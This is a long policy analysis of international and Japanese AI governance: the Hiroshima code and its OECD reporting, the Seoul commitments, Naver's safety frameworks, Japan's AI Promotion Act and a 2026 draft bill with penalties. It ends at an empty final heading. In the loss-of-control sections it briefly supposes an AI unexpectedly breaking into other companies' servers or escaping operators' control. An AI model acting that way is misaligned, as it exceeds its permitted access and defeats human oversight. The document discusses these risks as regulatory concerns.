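The G7 also tells organizations not to develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The code doesn't define "substantial" or name anyone who would decide which risks qualify. The governments intended it as an interim measure while they worked on more lasting rules, and they promised to develop tools for monitoring how companies carried it out.

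### The OECD questionnaire

The main monitoring tool is the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, a questionnaire that companies fill in about themselves. The OECD opened it in February 2025. It has seven sections and 39 items, according to the communications ministry's June 2026 guide for filers. The OECD asks how companies classify risks, test a system before it leaves development, protect model weights and respond to incidents. Companies answer most questions in free text. Because the questions are about methods, the OECD asks whether a company publishes its red-teaming results, but not what those results were.

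*A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) reports that an OECD analysis of the first 20 company submissions found wide variation, partly because the form had so little structure.

The OECD (2026) launched the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* on 28 May 2026. It combines tick boxes with text fields and marks which questions suit model developers, application developers and deployers. Several of the questions are an improvement. Companies now have to describe who has the authority to release a model and what evidence that person needs. Another question, which refers to the Seoul commitments, covers how companies define the thresholds at which severe risks become "unreasonable". Companies that build or use AI agents can report whether people approve sensitive actions or can interrupt them, so the questionnaire now covers some of the human oversight that the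 code left out.

Companies can easily avoid the harder questions. A company without formal thresholds may describe its decision process instead, and one without controls on its agents can tick "not currently implemented". Tick boxes make reports easier to compare but no more informative. Two companies can both tick "internal red teaming" even if one spent an afternoon on it and the other spent three months.

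### Who has filed

The OECD's *Browse Reports* lists 25 reports from the first round and 35 from the 2026 round, the latest dated 19 November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed reports in both rounds.

Nine of the 25 first-round filers were Japanese, more than from any other country. The 2026 round has eight Japanese filers. Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT and Rakuten filed again, and Ubie and Cognisant joined them. SoftBank, Preferred Networks and ABEJA had not filed a new report by 19 November, although all three were on the OECD's May list of organizations pledging to use version 2.0. Only about 20 of the more than 50 organizations on that list had filed by then. The OECD accepts reports at any time and encourages annual updates, but a company that misses a year faces no penalty.

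Fayston Preparatory School was the only Korean filer in the first round. It filed again in 2026, and By My Side Labs became the second Korean filer in November. Naver and Samsung did not file in either round, although the framework is open to organizations outside the G7.

The growth from 25 to 35 reports is less impressive than it looks because the OECD opened version 2.0 to companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. The new filers include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Ten of the 35 reports come from France, which held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch. Many of these organizations will never train a frontier model. Their reports may be useful to their customers, but they provide little evidence of whether the developers the G7 had in mind are following the code.

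### What two Japanese developers disclosed

Preferred Networks is a Japanese company that develops AI chips and trains its own language models, called PLaMo. Its answers in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) are short and fairly candid. The company says it requires security testing for its products, trains staff at least once a year and offers no rewards for reporting flaws. It reported no incidents involving advanced AI. It also links to a blog post and a paper with information about the training data for one of its models, PLaMo 100B, which is more than many developers publish.

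The company gave conflicting answers about red teaming. Asked how it tests whether a system is ready to leave development, it wrote that it was "considering" red teaming for its language-model products, but elsewhere it wrote that it does this "as necessary". The two answers might describe different products, or one might be a plan and the other a policy. A regulator would have asked the company to clarify, but the OECD published both answers unchanged.

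The company does not disclose test results "unless required by contract", so customers may see them but the public cannot. It doesn't mention testing for weapons assistance, offensive cyber capabilities or self-replication, all of which are on the G7's list. When the OECD asked how the company works with others on systemic risks, the company answered that it had set up an internal governance team.

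Preferred Networks relies on the AI Guidelines for Business and quality guidance for AI products to define risk. It also says it sits on METI's study group for those guidelines and on a communications ministry body concerned with the reporting framework, though this involvement evidently didn't lead it to report more fully.

NEC, a much larger electronics and IT company, wrote a longer report but disclosed less in some places. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), NEC describes its internal AI governance rules as confidential and says that it explains problems to the customers concerned but does not share AI incidents publicly. Under independent external testing, it describes penetration tests by in-house specialists or by teams from other NEC group companies, though it adds that outside parties carry out security assessments of its generative AI. Most readers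 would not take "independent external" to include an in-house team, although such a team can find real flaws if it did not build the system.

### The promise made in Seoul

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered commitments. At their center is a procedure for deciding when a model is too dangerous:

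1. The company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It explains how it chose them and gives specific examples.
2. It assesses its models before deployment, and before and during training as appropriate, and monitors how close they are to a threshold.
3. It applies safeguards and judges the risk that remains.
4. It continues only if that risk stays below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguards would be enough, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

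Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. In the framework, the company would assign internal responsibility for the work and explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risk.

The promise to stop in the Seoul commitments applies to development as well as release, which matters because somebody could steal a dangerous model before its release, or it could cause harm inside the company. Nothing in the Hiroshima code is as clear. It should also be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a company can't meet the Seoul commitment with a vague statement about acting responsibly.

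Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own risk threshold, runs the tests and judges the remaining risk. It consults its government only "as appropriate", and it may withhold commercially sensitive information when the harm from disclosure would outweigh the public benefit. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company with less advanced models could fairly argue that they do not apply to it, even if its models would have been among the most capable in 2024.

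Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, welcomed the pledge but argued that governments would have to add regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. More companies have joined since the summit. The day after the original pledge, Korean firms also signed a separate, much milder business pledge. Asia Business Daily's report on the "Seoul Business Pledge" lists Kakao, SK Telecom, KT and LG AI Research alongside Naver and Samsung. Their promises included cooperating with AI safety institutes and helping people identify AI-generated content.

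### Naver's two frameworks

Naver runs a leading Korean search engine and develops the HyperCLOVA X language models. Naver (2024) published its AI Safety Framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the summit and well before the deadline.

Naver's 2024 framework covers two kinds of risk, loss of control and misuse. Naver defines loss of control as AI causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", and its main example of misuse is biochemical weapons. For loss of control, it set a goal of evaluating frontier systems every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. It suggested training compute as a possible indicator of performance. For example, if Naver's last evaluated model had used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 would trigger an early evaluation. Naver did not describe the evaluation or name a result that would stop a release.

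To address misuse, Naver sorted systems by purpose (general or special) and need for safeguards (low or high). It would withhold a general-purpose system with a high need until it had added protection. Its instruction for a special-purpose system with a high need was "Do not deploy", though it described this as a case that might arise "in theory".

Naver has only partly fulfilled the Seoul promise. It published a framework about severe risks and included a condition for withholding a system, but "high need for safeguards" is not a measurable threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compares three early company policies without scoring them. All three developers committed to protecting model weights from theft and to evaluations that draw out a model's full capabilities, and they set conditions for halting development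 as well as deployment. Naver's 2024 framework has no section on protecting weights and no condition for halting development.

Naver (2026) published a new version, ASF 2.0, on 7 July 2026, and now calls the original a "beta".

| | 2024 framework | ASF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons | Harm to life and physical safety, economic harm and unjust discrimination, affecting users, the public or the "AI service ecosystem" |
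| When Naver evaluates | Every three months, or when performance rises sixfold | Before and after a service launches, depending on its risk |
| Strongest measure | Do not deploy | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating safety afterward |
| Who makes the final decision | The board or its risk management committee | The board, through its risk management committee |

Naver gives sensible reasons for the change. Its services now combine several models, some of them from other companies, and a model that is safe in a search engine may not be safe in a shopping agent. Korea's AI Basic Act had also come into force, and Naver reserves its strictest treatment for services in areas where what the law calls high-impact AI is used. The company created an AI Safety Center in March 2026 to work with the teams that run its services. For someone using Naver's shopping agent, ASF 2.0 may well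 be the more useful document.

As a response to the Seoul commitments, though, Naver's newer version is a step backward. It drops loss of control, biochemical weapons, the quarterly evaluations, the sixfold trigger and the "do not deploy" instruction. Naver writes that it built on the misuse risks in the earlier version and will determine whether each service meets its safety standards, but it doesn't publish those standards. A chatbot that could help with weapons design would presumably count as a general service with a broad scope, which must have "safety measures suited to the service context" before launch.

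The Seoul signatories agreed that they could change their approaches if they publicly explained why. Naver has explained why it added services to its framework, but not why it dropped loss of control. Its argument that model safety alone is "no longer enough" does little to justify doing less work on model safety. Naver could reasonably reply that its models are not at the frontier, but it should then say so.

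### Publicity without an audit

The case for both regimes depends largely on public reporting. Once a company publishes its practices under its own name, customers and journalists can compare them with its rivals' practices and with its own report from the previous year. A false answer would embarrass the company and might matter in a lawsuit. Publishing also costs little, and a company abroad can take part without giving a foreign inspector access to its models.

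The OECD's questionnaire has made some useful information public. Without it, few people outside Preferred Networks would know that in 2025 the company was still only considering red teaming for some products. Reporting also seems to have benefits inside companies. In the University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026), a guide for organizations preparing to report, NTT credits its role in the Hiroshima process with strengthening cohesion across the group's international work. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework* page also lists several internal benefits that filers reported. A form that makes the legal, security and research departments agree on one answer can be useful even if nobody else reads it. These benefits support the case for self-assessment, but they are not evidence that reporting puts outside pressure on companies.

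Naver's new framework was a fair test of that pressure. A signatory had removed its most serious risk category and its clearest promise not to deploy, and both versions were public. Lee (2026) covered the launch for the Korean news outlet Edaily in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, describing the change as an expansion, as Naver did, and not mentioning the removals. One article is weak evidence about the press as a whole. Still, publicity only creates pressure if somebody compares the documents, which takes time and some knowledge of the subject.

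The OECD warns that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the reports, and that recognition under the Hiroshima brand does not certify compliance with the code. Nobody checks the test logs, so even a careful reader can only compare one statement with another. The incentives are also somewhat perverse, since a company that admits to a gap is easier to criticize than one that writes vaguely or doesn't take part. Preferred Networks gets more criticism in this report than Samsung does, largely because it answered the questions.

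An audit could be simple. An outside examiner could pick one answer, such as "we conduct red teaming as necessary", and ask for evidence of when the company last did it, on which model, and what changed as a result. Version 2.0 comes close to this in one place, where companies can report that a national AI safety institute took part in their red teaming. The institute could confirm or deny that claim, while most of the other answers involve no second party who could.

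## Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025

The Hiroshima and Seoul texts are not binding, and Japan had no statute devoted to AI until 2025. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed one on 28 May, and it came into force in two steps, on 4 June and 1 September. According to the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, the government aims to make Japan the "friendliest country to develop and utilize AI".

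The AI Promotion Act, in the English version from Japanese Law Translation (2025), has 28 articles, most of which instruct the government to support research, share computing facilities, train specialists and write a national AI plan. The law also created an Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, made up of the prime minister and every other minister. Only three articles matter much to developers, and none of the three carries a penalty. Under Article 7, businesses must cooperate with government measures. Under Article 13, the government issues a guideline, and under Article 16 it investigates harm and gives guidance or advice.

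### Who has to cooperate

Article 7 covers anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI, or intends to, and anyone else who intends to use AI in business. Japan's Cabinet Office wrote in its drafting notes for the bill that it saw no need to separate companies that already use AI from those that only plan to. The article sets no size limit or compute threshold, so a bakery that plans to forecast its sales with AI and a company that sells access to a frontier model are both "utilization business operators".

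These businesses should "endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries by actively using AI, which turns Keidanren's old slogan about an obligation to use AI into something close to law. They also "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. This wording is deliberately stronger than that for research institutes, which Article 6 covers, and ordinary citizens, who only have to endeavor to cooperate.

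A laboratory that trains a powerful model purely for research, with no product or service planned, arguably has only the weaker duty. Most commercial developers could not make this argument because they sell what they build.

Foreign companies are harder for officials to deal with. The Act grew out of an expert panel's report, which Japan's Cabinet Office published in February 2025. The panel noted that most generative AI used in Japan comes from abroad, and argued that exempting foreign suppliers would put Japanese ones at a disadvantage. It wanted rules that clearly covered both, and suggested that officials could approach a foreign company through its Japanese branch or representative. The definition in Article 7 is wide enough to include foreign companies. But the Act doesn't require them to appoint a representative in Japan, and it is hard to see what officials could do if a foreign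 company ignored their letters.

The Act is also vague about what cooperation involves. The panel mainly meant sharing information, since the government cannot investigate an accident or learn how companies manage risk unless they answer questions. But the Act gives officials no power to compel documents, enter an office or examine a model. Under Article 25, the headquarters can request materials from ministries, local governments and public corporations. It can ask anyone else for cooperation only when it finds this "particularly necessary", and the drafters gave the example of hearing from outside experts.

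Article 7 is therefore legally binding, but the Act sets no penalty or other consequence for breaching it. A developer that refuses to answer a reasonable question is probably in breach.

### The guideline of December 2025

Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines that follow the intent of international norms. Japan's Cabinet Office, which had the Hiroshima texts in mind, reasoned that existing norms don't oblige countries to impose binding rules on their people, so a non-binding guideline is enough to carry them out. This is correct, but it also means that Japan, which led the work on a voluntary international code, could then cite that code as a reason to keep its domestic rules voluntary.

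The headquarters adopted the guideline on 19 December 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025) starts from the Social Principles of 2019 and has separate sections for businesses and research institutes, for government and for citizens. The section for businesses covers overseas companies too, and research institutes come under it when they provide their AI to others. It has five headings:

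- **Governance.** A company should identify, assess and handle risks from design to deployment, and involve its management in monitoring them.
- **Transparency.** It should explain, within reasonable limits, where training data and outputs come from. It should also tell users about the system's limits, prohibited uses and data collection policies.
- **Safety.** It should assess whether criminals could misuse the system, for instance for fraud or cyberattacks, and take measures against this. It should also suppress false, biased or otherwise inappropriate outputs and prevent unintended operation.
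- **Continuity.** It should have a plan for keeping services running, or restoring them quickly, after a failure.
- **Data holders.** It should keep talking to the owners of intellectual property. Businesses whose AI has a large social impact should also look for ways to return some of the benefits to them.

Some footnotes are more demanding than the main text. When a developer is asked to disclose training data, the headquarters wants the developer to respond as far as possible. Even if the data is a trade secret, the developer is expected to consider the request sincerely and discuss it. Another footnote calls a mix of internal and independent external tests, such as red teaming, "desirable".

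Frontier risk gets less attention. The headquarters mentions cyberattacks several times but not chemical or biological weapons, which the panel had mentioned ten months earlier. It wants a human to make the final decision on the scope and conditions for using AI. That decision is about where to use a system, so a company could do this without ever testing whether anyone can stop the system once it is running. Developers who want more detail need to consult the Hiroshima code and the AI Guidelines for Business.

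The English translation repeatedly uses "shall" and "required", but the stated purpose is to encourage "voluntary and proactive efforts". The headquarters also declined to set a single standard of appropriateness. Each company decides what is appropriate given its size, its role and the risks of its AI.

Article 7 does little to make the guideline binding indirectly. It requires businesses to cooperate with government measures, which include the guideline. But because the effort requested is voluntary, a company cooperates by making some effort and judges for itself how much is enough. At most, a developer that refused even to consider the guideline might be in breach of Article 7.

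Businesses aren't entirely sure of this soft law's legal basis either. In January 2026 comments on the separate draft code about training data, the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, asked the government to specify which article of the Act the code is based on. It also complained that companies could not tell what would count as an adequate explanation for not complying, and asked that they be allowed to use their existing corporate governance and securities reports instead of a new format.

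### What the AI Basic Plan adds

The government adopted its first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025, four days after the guideline. The plan directs ministries, and for developers it mostly offers help. In a November 2025 outline, Japan's Cabinet Office called not using AI the greatest risk and promised better Japanese-language data, more data centers, support for advanced chips and facilities for testing AI.

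Under the outline's oversight provisions, the government would track changing risks through research under Article 16 and drastically strengthen Japan's AISI so that the institute could evaluate AI systems. A stronger institute would matter to developers even without new legal powers, because officials who can test a model themselves depend less on what its maker tells them. The outline also provided for revising the plan every year for the time being. The second plan followed on schedule in July 2026 and included the promise to keep the Act itself under review.

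### Can the government name a company?

Article 16 is the part of the Act closest to enforcement. Under it, the government collects information on trends in AI and analyzes cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights and interests. It then gives guidance, advice or information to research institutes, businesses and "other people", or takes "other necessary measures".

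The drafting notes give four examples of what Japan's Cabinet Office considered improper. One is training a model on data about computer viruses so that people without expertise can produce malware. Another is knowingly leaving pirate sites in the training data without trying to prevent outputs that resemble existing works. The other two are about users: a fraudster who imitates somebody's voice, and an employee who enters customers' personal details into a service without checking who will receive them.

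Lawyers often tell clients that the government can also publish a company's name. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* states that under Article 16 officials may disclose the name of a business that violates its obligations, when they consider it necessary. The idea came from the government, whose officials told the news agency Jiji in January 2025 that the bill would allow them to investigate malicious cases, instruct the business directly and then publish its name to inform the public and protect users. They had already ruled out penalties and orders to improve.

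The enacted text contains no power to publish names. Article 16 doesn't mention it, and neither does the explanation of that article in the drafting notes, which date from the same month as the Jiji report. In that explanation, the Cabinet Office mentions new policies, reviews of existing rules and public alerts about cases that may infringe people's rights. The expert panel wanted the government to inform the public of its findings after a serious incident, but it also asked officials to take account of trade secrets.

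When the lower house's cabinet committee approved the bill on 24 April 2025, it attached a resolution asking the government to make the risks of AI, and ways to avoid them, well known to businesses and citizens. This gives the government a reason to issue warnings, and a useful warning may have to identify the product. But the Diet's formal requests, including this one, create no separate power to punish a company by publicizing its name.

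Chambers is probably right that the government may name a company as part of informing the public, because "other people" can include the public and "other necessary measures" is a broad phrase. But its summary makes the power sound more definite than it is. It also ties the power to a violation of the Act, whereas an inquiry under Article 16 starts from harm to people's rights, so a company that cooperated fully could still be named in a public warning.

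If the government published a company's name, its reason for doing so would matter in court. Under Japan's general law on administrative procedure, following official guidance is voluntary, and officials must not treat a company unfavorably for declining. The government could fairly easily defend naming a company to warn users about a dangerous product, but it would have a much harder time defending the decision if it named the company for refusing to follow advice, especially as the AI Promotion Act contains no procedure for hearing the company's side first.

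### The Grok case

The government's approach faced a prominent test in January 2026, when people were using Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualized images of real people from photographs without their consent. The Cabinet Office asked X to improve its controls. Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for AI strategy, said on 16 January that the government would consider every option if the situation did not improve. X had announced that week that it was blocking Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

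The subject fits Article 16 well. A month earlier, the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters had listed sexually altered images among the harms that developers should prevent, and the lower house's cabinet committee had asked for more effective measures against deepfake pornography, particularly when it uses images of children. But a Japanese ministry doesn't need Article 16 to ask a company to change its product. Officials had given businesses this kind of informal guidance for decades before the Act.

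It would also be a mistake to credit Japan's request with the change, because X was under pressure from several governments at once, including some whose regulators could impose heavy fines. That pressure gave it good reasons to act whatever Japanese law provided. A better test of the law would be a harm that mostly affected people in Japan, attracted little attention elsewhere, and involved a foreign developer that preferred not to reply.

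### Who pays when AI causes harm

The AI Promotion Act has no rules on compensation, so victims must rely on older laws. The expert panel in the report from Japan's Cabinet Office matched 14 kinds of AI risk with the main laws that apply to them. Six of the 14 show how uneven the coverage is:

| Risk | The panel's example | Main existing laws |
|---|---|---|
| A product containing AI malfunctions | A self-driving car endangers people | Vehicle, medical product and workplace safety laws; tort law; product liability; compensation laws for car accidents and for harm by the state |
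| Deepfakes | Somebody turns a person's picture into a sexual image and spreads it | Tort law; criminal law on threats, defamation, obscenity and fraud; child pornography law; law on online platforms |
| Cyberattacks | Somebody uses generative AI to write a virus | Criminal law on malware; law against unauthorized access |
| False output | A chatbot invents information and misleads its user | Tort law; contract law |
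| Harmful attachment | A person absorbed in conversations with an AI dies by suicide | Basic law on suicide prevention |
| Loss of control | People can no longer control a human-level AI, and society is disrupted | None |

Under Japan's product liability law, an injured person must show that a product was defective but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The law covers manufactured physical goods, so it can apply to a car with faulty software but generally not to software on its own. The panel therefore listed this law for the car but not for the chatbot. Somebody who loses money by trusting a chatbot would need to show a breach of contract or prove negligence. Negligence is hard to prove when the evidence is in the developer's training records.

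The suicide example is weaker still, because the law the panel listed mainly sets out what government should do to prevent suicide. It gives a bereaved family little to use against a developer, so they would have to rely on general tort law.

The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters promised in its December guideline to clarify who is responsible when AI is involved. In April 2026, METI issued civil liability guidance that distinguishes between AI that assists people and AI that acts in their place. The guidance interprets existing law and creates no new duties.

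That distinction matters, for example, when a lender's AI system wrongly rates an applicant as a bad risk. If a loan officer reads the rating and then decides, a court would naturally ask whether the officer used it with reasonable care, and the lender is the obvious defendant. If the system rejects applicants without human review, there is no officer's decision to examine, so the court would instead ask whether the lender chose, configured and monitored the system properly, and whether the developer had warned the lender about known errors.

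The developer could have to pay in either case, but usually only if somebody proves that it failed to take reasonable care or broke its contract. This liability gives developers a reason to keep good records and describe their systems' limits honestly. It does less to prevent a catastrophe, since a company can't pay for damage far beyond its assets.

### Why the law has no penalties

The government's first reason for the Act is that Japan is behind in AI. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, private investment in AI in 2024 was about $0.9 billion in Japan, compared with $109.1 billion in the United States. About 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI, and 69% of Americans had. The government thinks public unease is part of the cause. In the drafting notes, the Cabinet Office cites a 2024 survey in which about seven in ten people who had never used AI felt more worried than hopeful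 about it. The Act is meant to reassure them without frightening companies.

The expert panel gave the legal reasons. It accepted that penalties make rules more effective, but argued that a rule with penalties has to define precisely what it forbids, which takes time, and AI may have changed by then. The panel doubted, for example, that training compute was a good basis for regulation, because some high-performing models no longer depended on scale. It also thought that Japanese companies take the law so seriously that a new rule could make them hold back research and services it didn't prohibit. It concluded that the law should intervene only where voluntary effort could not be expected to work, and that even duties without penalties have some effect.

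*透明性を起点としたAIの適正性確保に向けた提言* (2026), a policy paper by Kudo, Jitsuzumi and Ema, supports a similar approach. Fumiko Kudo and Arisa Ema had both served on the government's AI panels. The three argue that countries differ too much for their AI laws to converge soon, and favor incentives for companies to publish transparency reports. They also describe institutional investors as an overlooked source of pressure, citing an increase in shareholder proposals about AI transparency since 2023. Investors can get answers that a ministry can't, at least from listed companies, but they will mostly ask about risks to the company's value and are less interested in harm to other people.

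Critics of the Act can reasonably reply that if distrust keeps people from using AI, a law that cannot compel companies to do anything is poorly suited to reassuring them. Some of the evidence comes from the panel's own report, which cites an international survey in which only 13% of Japanese respondents thought current rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share among 17 countries, and 77% thought AI needed regulation.

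If Japanese firms obey the Act even though it has no penalties, and foreign firms don't, the Act restrains the domestic industry it is meant to help but not its foreign competitors. The panel had wanted to treat domestic and foreign firms equally. A modest penalty for refusing to answer an official inquiry would reduce this imbalance without restricting anyone's research.

The panel's preference for existing law works better for some risks than for others. Defamation and fraud are already crimes, and the police can pursue anyone who uses AI to commit them. But these laws mostly deal with harm after it happens, and with the person who misused the system. They don't require a developer to find out before release whether its model can help with a cyberattack. On weapons and cyberattacks, the panel only asked the responsible ministries to consider further measures.

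There is a reasonable case for studying a technology before regulating it, and Article 16 gives officials a mandate to do so. But the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to cooperate, so the government may learn mainly about developers it is less worried about. Ministers seem to have accepted part of this criticism, since in 2026 they proposed binding duties for developers of advanced AI.

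## Japan's 2026 proposal to bind developers of advanced AI

On 27 November 2026, a working group at Japan's Cabinet Office outlined a draft bill that would impose legal duties on companies that provide the most capable AI and penalize those that defy the government. The duties would be added to the AI Promotion Act, which currently has no penalties. The government has yet to finalize the bill and submit it to the Diet, so no company has to comply with it.

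The proposal would leave nearly all AI under the existing laws and voluntary guidelines, and a company with the new duties would not be punished immediately for neglecting its safety measures. But the duties would extend to loss of control. In 2025, the government's own experts could not name an existing law that covered this risk.

### From first meeting to draft bill in 30 days

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promised a review of the Act on 10 July 2026, the day the government settled its draft of the second AI Basic Plan. In remarks published by the Prime Minister's Office, she mentioned the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and said she wanted to change the rules so that the government could evaluate high-performance models. On 22 October, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara told the minister responsible for AI to press ahead with the review and with strengthening AISI, according to the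 same office.

The working group has seven members. George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs it. The others are another law professor, a computer scientist, two practicing lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren. Three of the members, Keiji Tonomura, Atsushi Okada and Naoto Ikegai, had earlier helped write *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024), a draft for a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. It raised the question of whether frontier models needed legal regulation and described Europe, the United States and China as moving toward such regulation.

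The group worked quickly:

- On 28 October, members discussed what the present Act could not do.
- On 11 November, officials presented a first draft in four parts, and the group heard from six companies.
- On 18 November, the group circulated a fuller outline in writing instead of meeting.
- On 27 November, it outlined the draft bill.

The working group outlined binding duties in 30 days, while the ministries have given themselves until March 2027 to deal systematically with AI agents in their voluntary guidelines. Officials usually defend soft law as the faster option, and this comparison is some evidence against that. But an outline is much easier to produce than a statute, and turning this one into law may be slow.

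### The trouble with Article 16

Under Article 16 of the current Act, the government can investigate harm and give advice, but it cannot force a company to answer. 日本時事新聞, which has followed the group through the Cabinet Office's papers, reports several criticisms from the minutes of the first meeting. The minutes do not identify the speakers.

One view was that voluntary information gathering worked in some areas but not in others, and that hard law might now be needed for some disclosures. Members also noted that Article 16 applies once an infringement has happened, and asked whether the government could demand a report while harm was still a possibility. Another criticism was that industry-specific laws mostly apply close to the point of use, which leaves no rules for when a company is developing and experimenting with a model.

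The 18 November outline also said that some businesses had not cooperated with government investigations under Article 16. According to 日本時事新聞, the outline does not identify the businesses or the investigations, so it is impossible to tell whether this was a common problem or limited to a few minor cases. Still, the experts behind the 2025 Act had expected duties without penalties to have some effect, and the government was citing non-cooperation little more than a year after the Act came fully into force.

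### One square out of four

Officials limited the new duties with a two-by-two grid, which they presented on 11 November. It sorts AI by performance and by the kind of risk:

| | Specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| **AI above a set level of performance** | Strong need for hard law | Existing laws and guidelines |
| **Other AI** | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

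The specified risks are cyberattacks, terrorism using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behavior that seriously disrupts society. A powerful model that produces biased hiring recommendations would belong in the top right square, and its provider would have no new duty regarding that bias. A weak model that gives a little help with malware would belong in the bottom left.

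The grid fits views that Shishido had held for some time. In *「AIのリスク」と制度的対応についての意見* (2024), slides for an earlier government panel, Shishido argued for combining hard and soft law, and warned that a general "AI Act" would almost inevitably regulate too much or too little while people were still learning how AI was used. Shishido thought it better to imagine specific risks and then divide the work among developers, providers and users.

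Members of the new group were wary of going further. Some argued that AI law should not address every risk, since privacy and industry laws already cover many of them. Members also worried that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the rules applied to them. The group's outline therefore rejects regulating AI development and use as such, and keeps the national policy of promoting both.

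The group also separated companies that provide AI as a service from people who use it. It prioritized duties for providers because existing laws do not cover providers well, while criminal law and industry laws already cover much of what users do.

I think the grid is a reasonable way to start, but the bottom left square depends heavily on where the performance line falls.

### What a provider would have to do

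The 18 November outline lists five items for the law: safety measures, reports, recommendations and orders, penalties, and a larger role for AISI. They would work roughly as follows for a company above the performance line.

1. **Safety measures.** The provider takes steps to keep its AI safe from the specified risks. A Kyodo report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT Home gives two examples. The AI should refuse to explain how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and the provider should prevent it from unexpectedly breaking into other companies' servers.
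2. **Reports.** The provider tells the government when serious harm occurs. It also has to answer when the government asks for information.
3. **Recommendation.** If officials find the safety measures inadequate, they recommend improvements.
4. **Order.** If the provider ignores the recommendation, they can order it to act.
5. **Penalty.** If the provider disobeys the order, it faces punishment.

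If a company sells access to a model that readily explains how to break into a hospital's network, it has breached its safety duty. But it faces a penalty for the weak safeguards only after it has ignored a recommendation and then disobeyed an order. Refusing to tell officials what safeguards it has can itself lead to a penalty.

The working group deliberately chose what it calls "indirect" penalties, according to 日本時事新聞, rather than direct penalties for what a company does or fails to do in developing or using AI. This partly answers the 2025 experts' objection that a rule with penalties has to define precisely what it forbids, because the statute can contain a broad duty and officials can put the precise instructions in an order to one company.

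The drawback is that developers face no penalty for a first failure, however serious. The procedure also depends on officials noticing a problem early enough to go through two rounds of correspondence, so it is poorly suited to an attack that unfolds in hours. At the first meeting, members raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct punishment where public safety was at stake. The outline rejects direct punishment, and its five items do not include emergency orders.

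It is also unclear whether a company would be penalized for hiding an accident. The outline's list of items includes penalties for breaching the duty to report, which would seem to cover a company that conceals serious harm. But its explanation of indirect penalties refers to companies that fail to respond when the government asks for a report or recommends action. On that reading, a company that hid an accident would face no penalty unless it then failed to respond to the government. The bill needs to settle this, because officials cannot ask about an accident they don't know about.

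None of the five items requires a provider to keep records either, so a company that logged very little could answer an official request truthfully and reveal almost nothing.

### The reported fines and prison terms

Press reports give figures for the penalties, but the evidence for them is weak. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders and up to a year in prison for individuals. It also describes on-site inspections where safeguards are inadequate, penalties for false reports, and a power to name companies that do not follow recommendations or orders.

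Faisal attributes all this to the draft bill without identifying a document. The 18 November outline does not specify a maximum fine or the type of penalty. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) confirms that the 27 November outline includes penalties, but the article gives no amount and does not mention prison or inspections. The figures may well be right, but they remain unconfirmed.

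If they are right, the fine of 100 million yen is small, and a large developer could easily pay it. The working group's papers list maximum penalties of 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros under the EU's AI Act, and $1 million under state laws such as California's. Prison for a responsible manager would be a stronger deterrent. Inspections might matter more than either, because officials who can enter a company's premises need not rely entirely on its answers. An explicit power to name companies would also remove the doubt about whether Article 16 allows it.

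### Loss of control

The proposal covers loss of control, although Jiji's short report mentions only cyberattacks. When the Cabinet Office set up the working group, it cited concern that high-performance AI might behave unexpectedly and put people's lives in serious danger. The 18 November outline includes unexpected behavior among its specified risks. Kyodo gives the example of an AI breaking into another company's servers, which could happen without a malicious user.

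The proposal goes further than Japan's earlier guidelines, which are voluntary on this point, because it would let the government order a provider to improve.

However, the outline as reported does not specify what a provider should do to stay in control of its system. None of the five items mentions human oversight or calls for a test of whether operators can shut a system down. Officials could presumably demand such a test as a safety measure, but a company could not tell from the outline whether to expect one.

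The timing of the duty is also a problem. The outline applies to "AI service providers", meaning those who offer information processing services that use AI, but a model can be dangerous before its developer offers it to anyone. Members had pointed out that no rules cover development and experiments, and officials had planned to work out how to treat research, development and service provision. A duty tied to the service would still leave much of development and experimentation without rules, unless the bill also covers a provider's unreleased models.

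### How much performance is too much

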